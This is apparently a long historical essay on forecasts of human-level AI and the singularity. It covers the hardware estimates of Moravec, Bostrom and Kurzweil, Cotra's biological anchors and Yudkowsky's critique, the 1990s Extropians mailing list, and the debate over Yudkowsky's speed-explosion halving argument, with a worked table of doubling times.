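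Changes in Moravec's assumed budget moved his predicted dates more than changes in his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second, and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By 1998 his estimate for the brain had risen a hundredfold, which adds ten years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. He had also cut the budget from billions of dollars to $1,000, and waiting for prices to fall by a factor of a few million adds more than thirty years. Together, the two changes roughly account for the move from the mid-1980s to the 2020s.

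### Bostrom's range and Kurzweil's dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), first written in 1997, used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second as the lower limit for the computing power needed to match a human brain. For the upper limit, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and about 5 bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. A computer at the upper limit could simulate every neuron separately, while one at the lower limit would need efficient shortcuts that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do.

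The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether their speed doubled every 12 or 18 months. Leading AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer to get such a machine. He also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, and his dates for the upper figure fall after that period.

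Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built reading machines for the blind, at first gave much wider ranges of dates. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he expected that sometime between 2020 and 2070 a machine would convincingly pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. He also expected a computer to be world chess champion by 2000. He estimated that the human visual system alone performs 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, as much as Moravec later estimated for the whole brain.

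Two years later, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. A specialised neural computer of the time performed 128 million, so matching the brain required about 27 doublings, which at 18 months each would have taken until about 2033. Kurzweil arrived at 2012 because he assumed that both the number of processing elements and their speed would double every 18 months, quadrupling total power. This assumption moved his date by about twenty years, more than a thousandfold error in his estimate for the brain would have moved it. In *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a June 1995 talk, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that a standard personal computer would match the brain's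 processing power in 2020 and that machines would reach human-level intelligence in about 2030.

Kurzweil wrote in 1992 that reaching parity would not slow Moore's law. He extended the curve to 2040, when a personal computer would simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times faster than a human one. Bostrom used the curve to date human-level AI, but he expected its arrival to change the pace of progress, because AIs would help to build better AIs. Even without that, he noted, faster chips would double the speed of an existing AI about every 18 months, and after a few doublings it would be what Vinge had called weakly superhuman.

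### Hardware without software

A computer as fast as a brain still needs software to act intelligently, and the parity calculation doesn't predict when that software will be written. A member of the Extropians' mailing list wrote that Moore's law would probably yield human-level AI within 20 years. Warrl kyree Tale'sedrin (1998) replied that it would probably supply the processing power, but that doubling the power of chips "produces no software".

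Moravec had raised the question himself in *After Life*, a 1989 essay. His main answer was that slow hardware had held software back. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second throughout, because researchers moved from multimillion-dollar machines to $10,000 workstations about as quickly as prices fell. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across country. If hardware speed determines how fast software improves, the date of parity is at least a rough guide to the date of AI.

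The economist Robin Hanson took this claim literally and asked why, if progress depended on each researcher's computer, one shouldn't dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations produce full AI in year 20. Dismissing half of them and doubling the computing power of the others brings it forward to year 19, and keeping only ten, each with a $10 million machine, brings it forward to year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do it, because the work takes a lot of trial and error and many contributions depend on luck. This was a significant concession, since the parity calculation has no term for the number of trials. Hanson replied that the model needed to specify how many trials AI would take and what each would cost.

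Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Progress had followed processor speed in chess, vision and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to limit progress, and had worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought, when most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous speed and knowledge. He maintained that computing power then set the pace of progress, though other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it. He also pointed out that evolution had produced intelligence through small steps, each useful in itself, in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments. He thought engineers could follow the same path much faster, and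 occasionally look at biology's solutions.

Bostrom estimated separately when the software would be possible. He proposed imitating the way the brain learns, which would require a few learning rules, a rough plan of the newborn cortex, and a supply of sights and sounds from cameras and microphones. He argued that the plan might be quite simple, because the cortex is flexible. In one experiment, researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years, by 2012. His main reason was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and was getting better instruments, and he had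 no curve to support the guess.

He also argued that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s were no evidence against AI, because no program could have succeeded on such slow machines. He was right about the hardware, but a lack of ideas might also have been enough to cause the failures. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By 2008 he gave superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by 2033. Moravec could reply that AI researchers didn't have the use of such machines, and he had never expected software to appear as soon as the hardware did. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected computers with the power of a brain to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty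 years after he expected people to have them at home.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, adapted the method to machine learning, in which a network learns from examples instead of having its knowledge written in by hand. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated how large a network would match the brain, how many examples it would need, and how much computing its training would take. She then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much developers would be willing to spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing required. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of it by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80%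 by 2100.

Training a large modern network takes far more computing than running it for a second or an hour, so the older parity dates left out a large computing requirement. Moravec had anticipated a smaller gap between training and running. In the 1998 paper he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, working through large training sets and copying the results into the robots. He did not include the factory computers in his forecast.

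Yudkowsky argued in a long essay in 2021 that the mistake went deeper than the choice of what to estimate. He wrote it as a dialogue, which begins in 1988 with an imaginary Moravec who has just predicted strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky's own character tells him that the date depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which people can graph
- the state of knowledge about how to build a mind, which is much harder to measure
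- the computing power that a builder would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

The computing power needed for strong AI falls as knowledge grows, and strong AI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing power meets that requirement. Someone who knows only the supply cannot say when this will happen. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design. Yudkowsky compares predicting AI from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy consumption of about 20 watts. Nobody would expect a thinking machine in the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains obviously use energy differently, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

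Comparing computing power to electric current goes a little too far, since a mind works by processing information. The imaginary Moravec's better argument is that evolution found the human brain blindly, so engineers with the same computing power shouldn't have too much trouble working out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching spiders' agility and vision.

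The real Moravec was more cautious than the one in Yudkowsky's dialogue. In *Mind Children* he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, if the trend held, and personal computers costing $1,000 to match them by 2030. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the price takes twenty years to fall ten-thousandfold, which accounts for the gap between the two dates. He wrote of human equivalence in forty years, which means 2028. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore unreliable as history, but his argument applies as well to 2028 as to 2010.

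Yudkowsky argued against Cotra that developers would probably reach strong AI by a route her calculation didn't describe, so her estimates of network size and training might not apply. Her model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, but he doubted that a steady rate could represent changes of approach. He also pointed out that her median was about thirty years away, the same interval that Charles Platt had mocked.

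Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make. He had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful for a more modest purpose, limiting the range of plausible dates. If a brain-sized network would work once trained, the cost of training it sets a rough latest date, and any better idea can only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky doubted the premise. He suspected that the GPT language models of the time, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. When the Open Philanthropy character in his dialogue asks how he can call the estimate both uninformative and too late, he concedes the inconsistency. He settles on saying that people could learn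 very little from the estimate, and that he separately expects AI to come sooner.

### The forecasts in 2026

| Forecaster | Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second in a $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | computer chess champion | by 2000 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a personal neural computer | 2012 | missed |
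| Bostrom, 1997 | 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | by 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | enough neuroscience to imitate the brain's learning | 2012 | missed |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a home computer | before 2030 | in the 2020s, with a good graphics card |

The last hardware comparison is rough because graphics cards reach such speeds only on some kinds of arithmetic. Still, the forecasters who extended an ordinary doubling curve did well over ten to thirty years, and Kurzweil's forecast from the quadrupling curve was wrong.

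Bostrom's forecast about software was wrong about backpropagation, a method that trains a network by working backwards from its errors. He set it aside because it scaled poorly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest AI systems. This partly supports Moravec, since a known method became powerful once people could run it on an enormous scale. But by Yudkowsky's account, computing power alone would not have been enough, because before about 2006 networks more than a few layers deep didn't train properly.

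Cotra's report has a mixed record. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credited her with predicting the AI boom and the success of scaling up, which most of her challengers had got wrong. Yet he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, since current forecasts mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he explains that her figures for spending and the price of computing were close, but that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, against her 30%. Over five years, that multiplies what a given amount of computing can do by 243, rather than by less than four. She had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task, and later research showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

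Cotra's error was therefore in the factor that Yudkowsky had said was hard to graph, while her estimates for the two that follow measurable trends held up well. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* concludes that Yudkowsky's point about method stands, because estimating the computing power that AI requires is the hard part and Cotra got it seriously wrong. But she had included algorithmic progress as a term in her model, so a reader could see which number to correct. Yudkowsky offered no alternative method for predicting when AI would arrive.

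The dates Moravec and Kurzweil gave for human-level machines, 2028 and 2030, have not yet arrived, but they are much closer to current forecasts than Cotra's median is, although she had thirty more years of evidence. This may be partly luck. The older calculations ignored the computing needed for training, which makes a date too early, and the decline in the computing needed for a given result, which makes it too late. Nobody in the 1990s had the numbers to know how nearly these two omissions would cancel.

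## The Extropians and the first online discussions

In the 1990s, much of the argument about these dates took place on the Extropians' mailing list. The movement had begun with a magazine. Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford, and moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He changed his name to remind himself always to improve. With another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, he published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), they printed 50 copies. The two men used "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy, as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, order and vitality.

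The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). *The Subculture* dates the Institute to 1990 and lists the futurist FM-2030 as a third founder. The Institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, where Hans Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would supersede people. The Institute started a website in 1996, which replaced the printed magazine a year later.

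The organisation was small. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. The Institute operated from an upstairs room in More's apartment, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web, which fits McClellan's figures only if most of them never joined the Institute.

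More summed up the movement's philosophy in five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Their initials spell "best do it so". Spontaneous Order was the political principle. Most of his readers shared More's view that free markets create order and governments mainly get in the way. In 1991 *Extropy* printed Morrow's essay on "privately produced law", an idea from the economist David Friedman, who wanted to do without the state altogether.

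The list's welcome message, which David McFadzean reposted in October 1996, promised newcomers "highly intellectually stimulating" reading, with a few rules to follow. By April 1997, according to a reminder headed *Meta: Remember The Faqs*, members who felt insulted had to reply off the list or make a formal complaint. Even defending one's honour in public counted as an attack and could lead to removal. Hughes still describes frequent abusive attacks on dissenting opinions, and women who left because of the "adolescent, hyper-masculine" style of argument.

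### What survives of the list

Almost nothing survives from the list's first five years. On 3 August 1996, More confirmed that no archive of that period existed and that the current one had started only a couple of weeks earlier. The organisers had treated the old list as private. A member guessed, in a message headed *History/archive of list*, that someone had once tried to sell the old messages on the American Information Exchange, an online marketplace that had since closed. Unless private copies turn up, nobody can check who brought Vinge's idea to the list or how its members received his 1993 essay. One of the few surviving records is a set of statistics that James D. Wilson forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list about cryptography. It shows only 24 messages between 23 May and 3 June 1994.

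The later record is large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* began with 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. It later added the successor list, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years, although one reader noticed a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives.

The archive is also the best check on who took part. Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members includes Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all argued at length in messages from 1996. It omits other documented posters from 1996 and 1997, such as Anders Sandberg, Dan Clemmensen and Carl Feynman. The list also includes Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, but being listed is weaker evidence of participation, because it could mean that someone wrote every day, subscribed without posting,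 or was a friend of the movement. Eric Drexler spoke at the 1994 conference, but that doesn't show that he regularly took part in the online debates.

### One interest among many

AI was not the group's main interest, at least at first. McClellan's long article covers cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), uploading (copying a mind into a computer), privatising the air, and the Extropian handshake. He never mentions artificial intelligence or the singularity. In *META*, Damien Sullivan supported a call for subject headers in December 1996 and suggested labels for politics, philosophy, space, cryonics, biology and literature, among others, but none for AI.

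*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste, Presson and colleagues, recommends ten basic books. Only one, Moravec's *Mind Children*, is mainly about intelligent machines. The others include Friedman on anarchism, Drexler on nanotechnology and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The FAQ also explains "agoric computing", in which programs would buy and sell memory and processor time from one another. Several members who were also involved with the Cypherpunks were interested in digital cash. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, counts Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo among the group and calls them the three likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin.

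These interests were more closely related than they seem. Reviving a frozen patient would require a way to repair cells, and nanotechnology was the usual candidate. Uploading would require a way to scan a brain and a computer large enough to run it. A machine smarter than people could presumably solve these problems sooner, so anyone who wanted the other technologies had a reason to care about AI. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion most firmly. Goertzel reports that by 2000 Yudkowsky thought the best course was to create a smarter computer and let it solve the other problems.

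Some Extropians meant something else by the singularity. The FAQ mainly defines it as the time when technological progress is fastest. New technology feeds more people, more people invent more technology, and growth eventually slows as it approaches physical limits such as the speed of light. Progress therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with the singularity at its steepest point. This singularity doesn't require a superhuman mind, and nothing after it would be unintelligible in principle. The FAQ mentions Vinge's meaning only as a different one, and describes it as a horizon that recedes as people approach it.

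According to the FAQ, members most often guessed that the singularity's "near edge" would come around 2035. A 1998 calculation supports this date by adapting the hardware estimates of Moravec and Bostrom. It puts the brain's processing capacity at 10¹⁷ bits a second, 50,000 times that of the hundred personal computers a company could buy for the cost of one engineer. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same money would buy the brain's capacity in about 31 years, which is closer to 2030 than to 2035.

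### Arguments from 1996 and 1997

In November 1996, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the weak step in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had written that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how quickly the task gets harder. He said smarter beings might take longer over each improvement, and people knew far too little to rule this out.

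Yudkowsky answered on 16 November that his argument required only greater speed, not greater intelligence. If computer power doubles for every two years that researchers spend on it, then once the researchers are running on computers, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. But this assumes that a doubling always takes two years of thought, the kind of assumption Hanson had questioned. If every doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and computer power would go on doubling every two years.

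Twelve days later, Yudkowsky (1996) gave a date for the singularity in *Nanotechnology*, where he introduced the idea in six lines to someone *Fortune* magazine had interviewed. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second, current computers at 10¹², and the doubling time at 18 months. At that rate, closing the gap takes about 25 years, and he added three for the runaway phase, arriving at approximately 2025. He also told his reader that human history would end in less than thirty years, a period that ended in November 2026. However, he called the arguments "actually totally implausible", saying they were too optimistic because real growth meets limits, as bacteria in a dish do, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

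When Yudkowsky proposed a pamphlet on the singularity titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", Finney responded on 30 November with a list of doubts. He noted that members already used the word in two senses. Some meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon beyond which earlier people could not comprehend events. In the second sense, he thought, humanity was already in one, since people from a few thousand years ago would find most modern activities incomprehensible. He considered progress in AI since the 1950s almost non-existent, so he would not rely on a breakthrough within three decades.

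Finney also observed that engineers already used fast computers to design faster ones. The feedback that was supposed to begin at the threshold had therefore been running for years, and he thought it was why growth was exponential. This is a good objection to treating feedback alone as proof of an explosion. Yudkowsky could answer that the human engineers in the loop had not become any faster, and that he was predicting what would happen when they did.

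Other threads were about how to use the idea. In October 1996, under the heading "Stopping the Singularity", Sandberg discussed one of five scenarios from a planning exercise, the only one that depended on a single powerful event. One participant had found it the most realistic of the five, but an economist had found it less likely than the others. Hanson was inclined to agree with the economist. Sandberg declined to give a probability and recommended watching for signs that the world was moving towards one scenario or another.

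In December, members accused Yudkowsky of "Singularity-worship" after he dismissed a question about what it would cost to restore a frozen patient's body. He had argued that the restoration would happen after the singularity, when all costs would be effectively zero. Yudkowsky replied that he had only wanted to quash an unnecessary thread, since some problems had to wait for smarter minds. His critics had a point, because anyone could use the same argument to end almost any discussion of the far future without showing that the singularity would happen.

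The clearest warning about the curves came after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist David Gelernter had argued in *Time* that computers would never be truly as smart as people, and Lorrey (1997), in *Deep Blue colmun in TIME, May 19th*, accused him of total ignorance of Moore's law. Carl Feynman replied on 25 June 1997 that Moore's law was "a rule of thumb, not a law of nature". He pointed out that commercial air transport had improved exponentially from 1903 to 1970 and then stopped, and that nobody in 1970 had known the improvement was over. He was still confident that computers powerful enough for AI were possible, because nature had already built brains and Drexler had worked out in detail how to make the hardware, but he was not confident about when they would arrive.

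Feynman said he would not be terribly surprised if chips stopped improving after one or two more generations, perhaps leaving processors at 500 megahertz for decades. Clock speeds did level off, though at about ten times that figure. Total computing power kept rising, contrary to his tentative expectation, because manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

### The predictions of 1995

Tabarrok's retrospective is about a set of forecasts from 1995. Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Drexler did worst of the seven. He expected that by 2026 engineers would have complete molecular assemblers, which are machines that build things atom by atom, and that people would be able to revive cryonics patients and upload minds, but none of this has happened.

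Drexler knew more about molecular assemblers than almost anyone, but unlike the forecasters of computing power, he had no measured trend for predicting when they would arrive. Finney had argued in his message of November 1996 that it is very hard to build an assembler without already having one, and he saw little progress since researchers had spelled out "IBM" in single atoms. The FAQ's answer on nanotechnology, by contrast, allows for as little as ten years and gives a personal guess of 20 or 25.

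Members knew that they should check their predictions against what happened. In March 2001 Randy Smith asked for volunteers to search the archive for failed predictions. He had tried it himself but found the search function too slow. Greg Burch replied with forecasts he had made three years earlier. A year later, some list members answered a poll on when the next event to "radically reshape the future of humanity" would happen. Their average answer was 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

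### Reaching outsiders

The Extropians first received wide publicity when the journalist Ed Regis attended their 1994 conference and wrote about them for *Wired*. Hughes credits the article with greatly increasing their visibility. McClellan's cover story in *The Observer* followed within months. Both writers were interested in the people. Max More told Regis why he had changed his name, and McClellan listened to a man who hoped to have several bodies at once. Readers of the *Observer* story would have learned a good deal about a Californian subculture but nothing about Vinge's argument.

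Damien Broderick's book *The Spike* (1997) was about the singularity itself. Broderick, an Australian writer of science fiction and popular science, belonged to the list and told its members on 1 December 1996 that he was about halfway through writing it. He expected it to be one of the first books to bring these ideas to a general audience, and thought "spike" would be easier to grasp than a term from mathematics. According to Clemmensen, the core of the book was a discussion on the list. Some members expected a "spike" in the graph of progress, an abrupt change that would probably start with a small group of people, while others expected a slower and broader "swell". This is close to Vinge's later distinction between a hard and a soft takeoff.

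Clemmensen called himself the most radical of them, since he had predicted in May 1996 that the singularity would come within a decade, by 2006. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) quotes his reasoning from a later edition. He argued that progress is exponential most of the time, but that people occasionally cross a threshold, such as the printing press or the computer, after which growth is faster. The singularity would be a threshold that let them produce the equivalent of further thresholds in very rapid succession. Clemmensen said that this was only an analogy, "not... a rigorous or even a non-rigorous mathematical model". The analogy also doesn't explain why the next threshold would set off runaway growth when printing and computers had not. Clemmensen's explanation was that a superintelligence would emerge from the internet and improve itself.

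Broderick also reports a talk that Vinge gave to computing professionals in San Diego in February 1995, which contains a possible answer to Feynman. Vinge agreed that every technology eventually levels off, but said that a long exponential curve is usually made up of many technologies, each taking over as the last levels off. Computing had followed this pattern. The pattern fails when no successor is ready, as in Feynman's example of air travel, and no one can tell from the past curve whether one will be. Vinge also mentioned, with a smile, that some enthusiasts had formed a "2014 Club" and settled on 13 May of that year.

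Broderick was undecided. He rated the curve leading to the singularity a five on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", with a flat Earth at ten. His evidence for Moore's law was sometimes poor. For example, he cited the largest known prime number, which grew from 378,632 digits in 1996 to more than two million in 1999. But the later records came from a project that pooled volunteers' computers, so their size partly reflected how many people had joined.

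The book's early reach was limited. Broderick (1997), in *The Spike, minting, uploads and me*, told the list that his publisher had no American distributor and was meeting resistance from publishers there. Yudkowsky had trouble finding out how Americans could buy it. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, called it a fine book, but regretted that it quoted his dramatic conclusions without most of the technical reasoning behind them. He decided that every striking conclusion should include a summary of its argument, because writers have to write for their "readers' readers".

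Believers in the singularity had a name by then, but it was not settled. The Extropian Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Clemmensen was still writing "singularitan" in 1997, and More (2001) left the word out of his lexicon of Extropian terms, although he called it one of the obvious ones to add. The 1991 date therefore seems to depend on later accounts. Yudkowsky later asked Plus for the word and redefined it to mean an activist rather than just a believer. In 1999 the Singularitarians got their own mailing list.

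### What a mailing list could and could not do

Arguments moved quickly on the list. Lorrey posted his attack on Gelernter at one o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon, and Feynman's objection arrived before nine the next morning. A reply in a journal of the time usually took months and needed an editor's approval. Nobody on the list needed a degree or a position, so a teenager could dispute the economics of self-improvement with Hanson, who was then at Caltech, and get an answer. Members also quoted one another line by line, which makes it easy to see which objections went unanswered.

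The disadvantage was that arguments rarely came to an end. Yudkowsky used the same doubling argument again twelve days later, in a letter to a stranger, with no editor to make him deal with Hanson's point about difficulty first. Conversations about the singularity tended to wander, according to the introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and this led to an organised debate with Vinge on the list in September 1998.

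The members were also not a fair sample of informed opinion. In the 2002 poll, more than 80% of respondents were male, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. People who thought AI was impossible or uninteresting had little reason to read 45 messages a day about the future. Hughes, a critic from the political left, found that members generally dismissed the possible catastrophes of new technology as easy to fix or worth the risk. Feynman had noticed that he seemed to be the "gloomy gus" on the list, always carping about limits, but came across as "a raving technological optimist" in any other group.

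## Eliezer Yudkowsky's case, 1996 to 2001

Eliezer Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the singularity in the passage of *True Names and Other Dangers* where Vinge described being unable to write about superhuman minds. According to his account in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky had grown up hoping to explore the galaxy as an uploaded mind and to build a planet of his own. Then he borrowed Vinge's book from a library and read, on page 47, that the creation of greater intelligences would put the world beyond human understanding. He immediately thought Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

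A few months later he published a web essay called "Staring Into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced it to the Extropians on 18 November, two days after arguing with Robin Hanson about whether smarter beings would find each improvement harder. He said it was meant to "forcibly drive home" how incomprehensible a smarter being would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. The essay therefore began from Vinge's concern with smarter minds, although its best-known argument is about faster chips.

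### The halving argument

The essay went through more than one version. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the argument from a later one, where it starts with three short statements:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. It doubles every two years of work.
3. It doubles every two subjective years of work.

A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it. A machine that thinks twice as fast as a person gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. Once machines of human ability take over the research, the doublings therefore come at the shrinking intervals that he had described to Hanson, and the total time is

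T = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives T/2 = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting gives T − T/2 = 2, so T is four years. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in the last day and a half of the four years.

The chip industry's record supports the statement about calendar years. The other two are interpretations of it. As long as all the researchers were human and thought at a constant speed, nobody could tell from the graph whether a doubling took two calendar years or two years of the researchers' thinking. The argument depends entirely on that difference, because if a doubling took two calendar years regardless, faster thinking would not shorten it.

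Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. He calls the process a "speed explosion" and says it is logically independent of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become endlessly faster without becoming smarter, or the reverse. The two can also be combined. If each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the same four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are close to them. He says he first came across the combination, and the word "singularity", on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

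### Hanson's objections

Hanson returned to the argument on 18 September 1998, during the organised debate on Vinge's concept. He quoted "Staring" at length and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He then asked whose thinking was supposed to set the speed of progress in hardware (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

One possibility was the thinking of all humanity. But the human population had grown enormously over many centuries in which computers did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without making hardware double three times as fast. The other possibility was the thinking of hardware researchers alone. Hanson believed their number had grown a great deal over the previous half-century with no matching fall in the doubling time, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that doubling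 the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next hardware doubling.

These objections are about the number of researchers, whereas the halving argument is about their speed. A second engineer often has to wait for the first to finish, but an engineer who thinks twice as fast finishes every step in half the time. So faster staff might have sped up the doublings even though extra staff did not. Hanson's evidence does undermine the argument's assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of work. If more and more people were needed to keep chips doubling on schedule, each doubling was taking more work than the last.

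Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected to the essay's statement that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the past rate of improvement. Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have designed current chips without the earlier ones. He expected this loop to continue but saw no reason for it to become explosive when it had so far been exponential. Hal Finney had made much the same point two years before.

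Yudkowsky answered Hanson less than three hours after the objections appeared. He said he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He did not consider the scenario even plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He called it a "least-case argument". He reasoned that anyone who accepted that the world would be unrecognisable in a million years was objecting only to the speed of the change, and that AIs able to alter the speed of progress would no longer follow the human curve.

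Yudkowsky was right that the human curve might stop applying, but this doesn't determine what would replace it. He appealed to the general behaviour of positive feedback, which he said vastly speeds things up and drives them to extremes. But a savings account also has positive feedback, since the interest earns interest, and it grows at a steady percentage as long as the rate stays the same.

### An illustration with harder doublings

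The strength of the feedback can be put into the halving argument with one more number. Suppose that each doubling needs *r* times as much work as the one before. Counting from zero, the *n*th doubling then needs 2rⁿ subjective years, and the machines doing the work run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start. It therefore takes

2(r/2)ⁿ years

The values of *r* in this table are invented for illustration:

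| r | First four doublings, in years | Total for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | no limit |

The total is finite only if *r* is below 2, in which case it is 4/(2 − *r*) years. "Staring" assumes that *r* is 1. If *r* is exactly 2, computing power grows as an ordinary exponential, and if *r* is above 2, it grows more slowly.

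Hanson's evidence suggests that *r* was greater than 1, but it is consistent with a wide range of values. If the number of engineers had grown by 7% a year while chips doubled every two years, each doubling would have needed about 1.14 times the work of the last, and the series would still have a finite sum. To refute the runaway, Hanson needed the work to double each time. Yudkowsky needed it to stay below that limit through many future doublings, even though engineers would presumably use up the easier improvements first.

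It would also be hard to tell from early results which case applied. Five doublings take just over nine years with *r* at 1.9 and ten years with *r* at 2. After a decade, an observer would see a difference of only about eleven months, even though growth reaches infinity after forty years if *r* is 1.9 and never does if *r* is 2.

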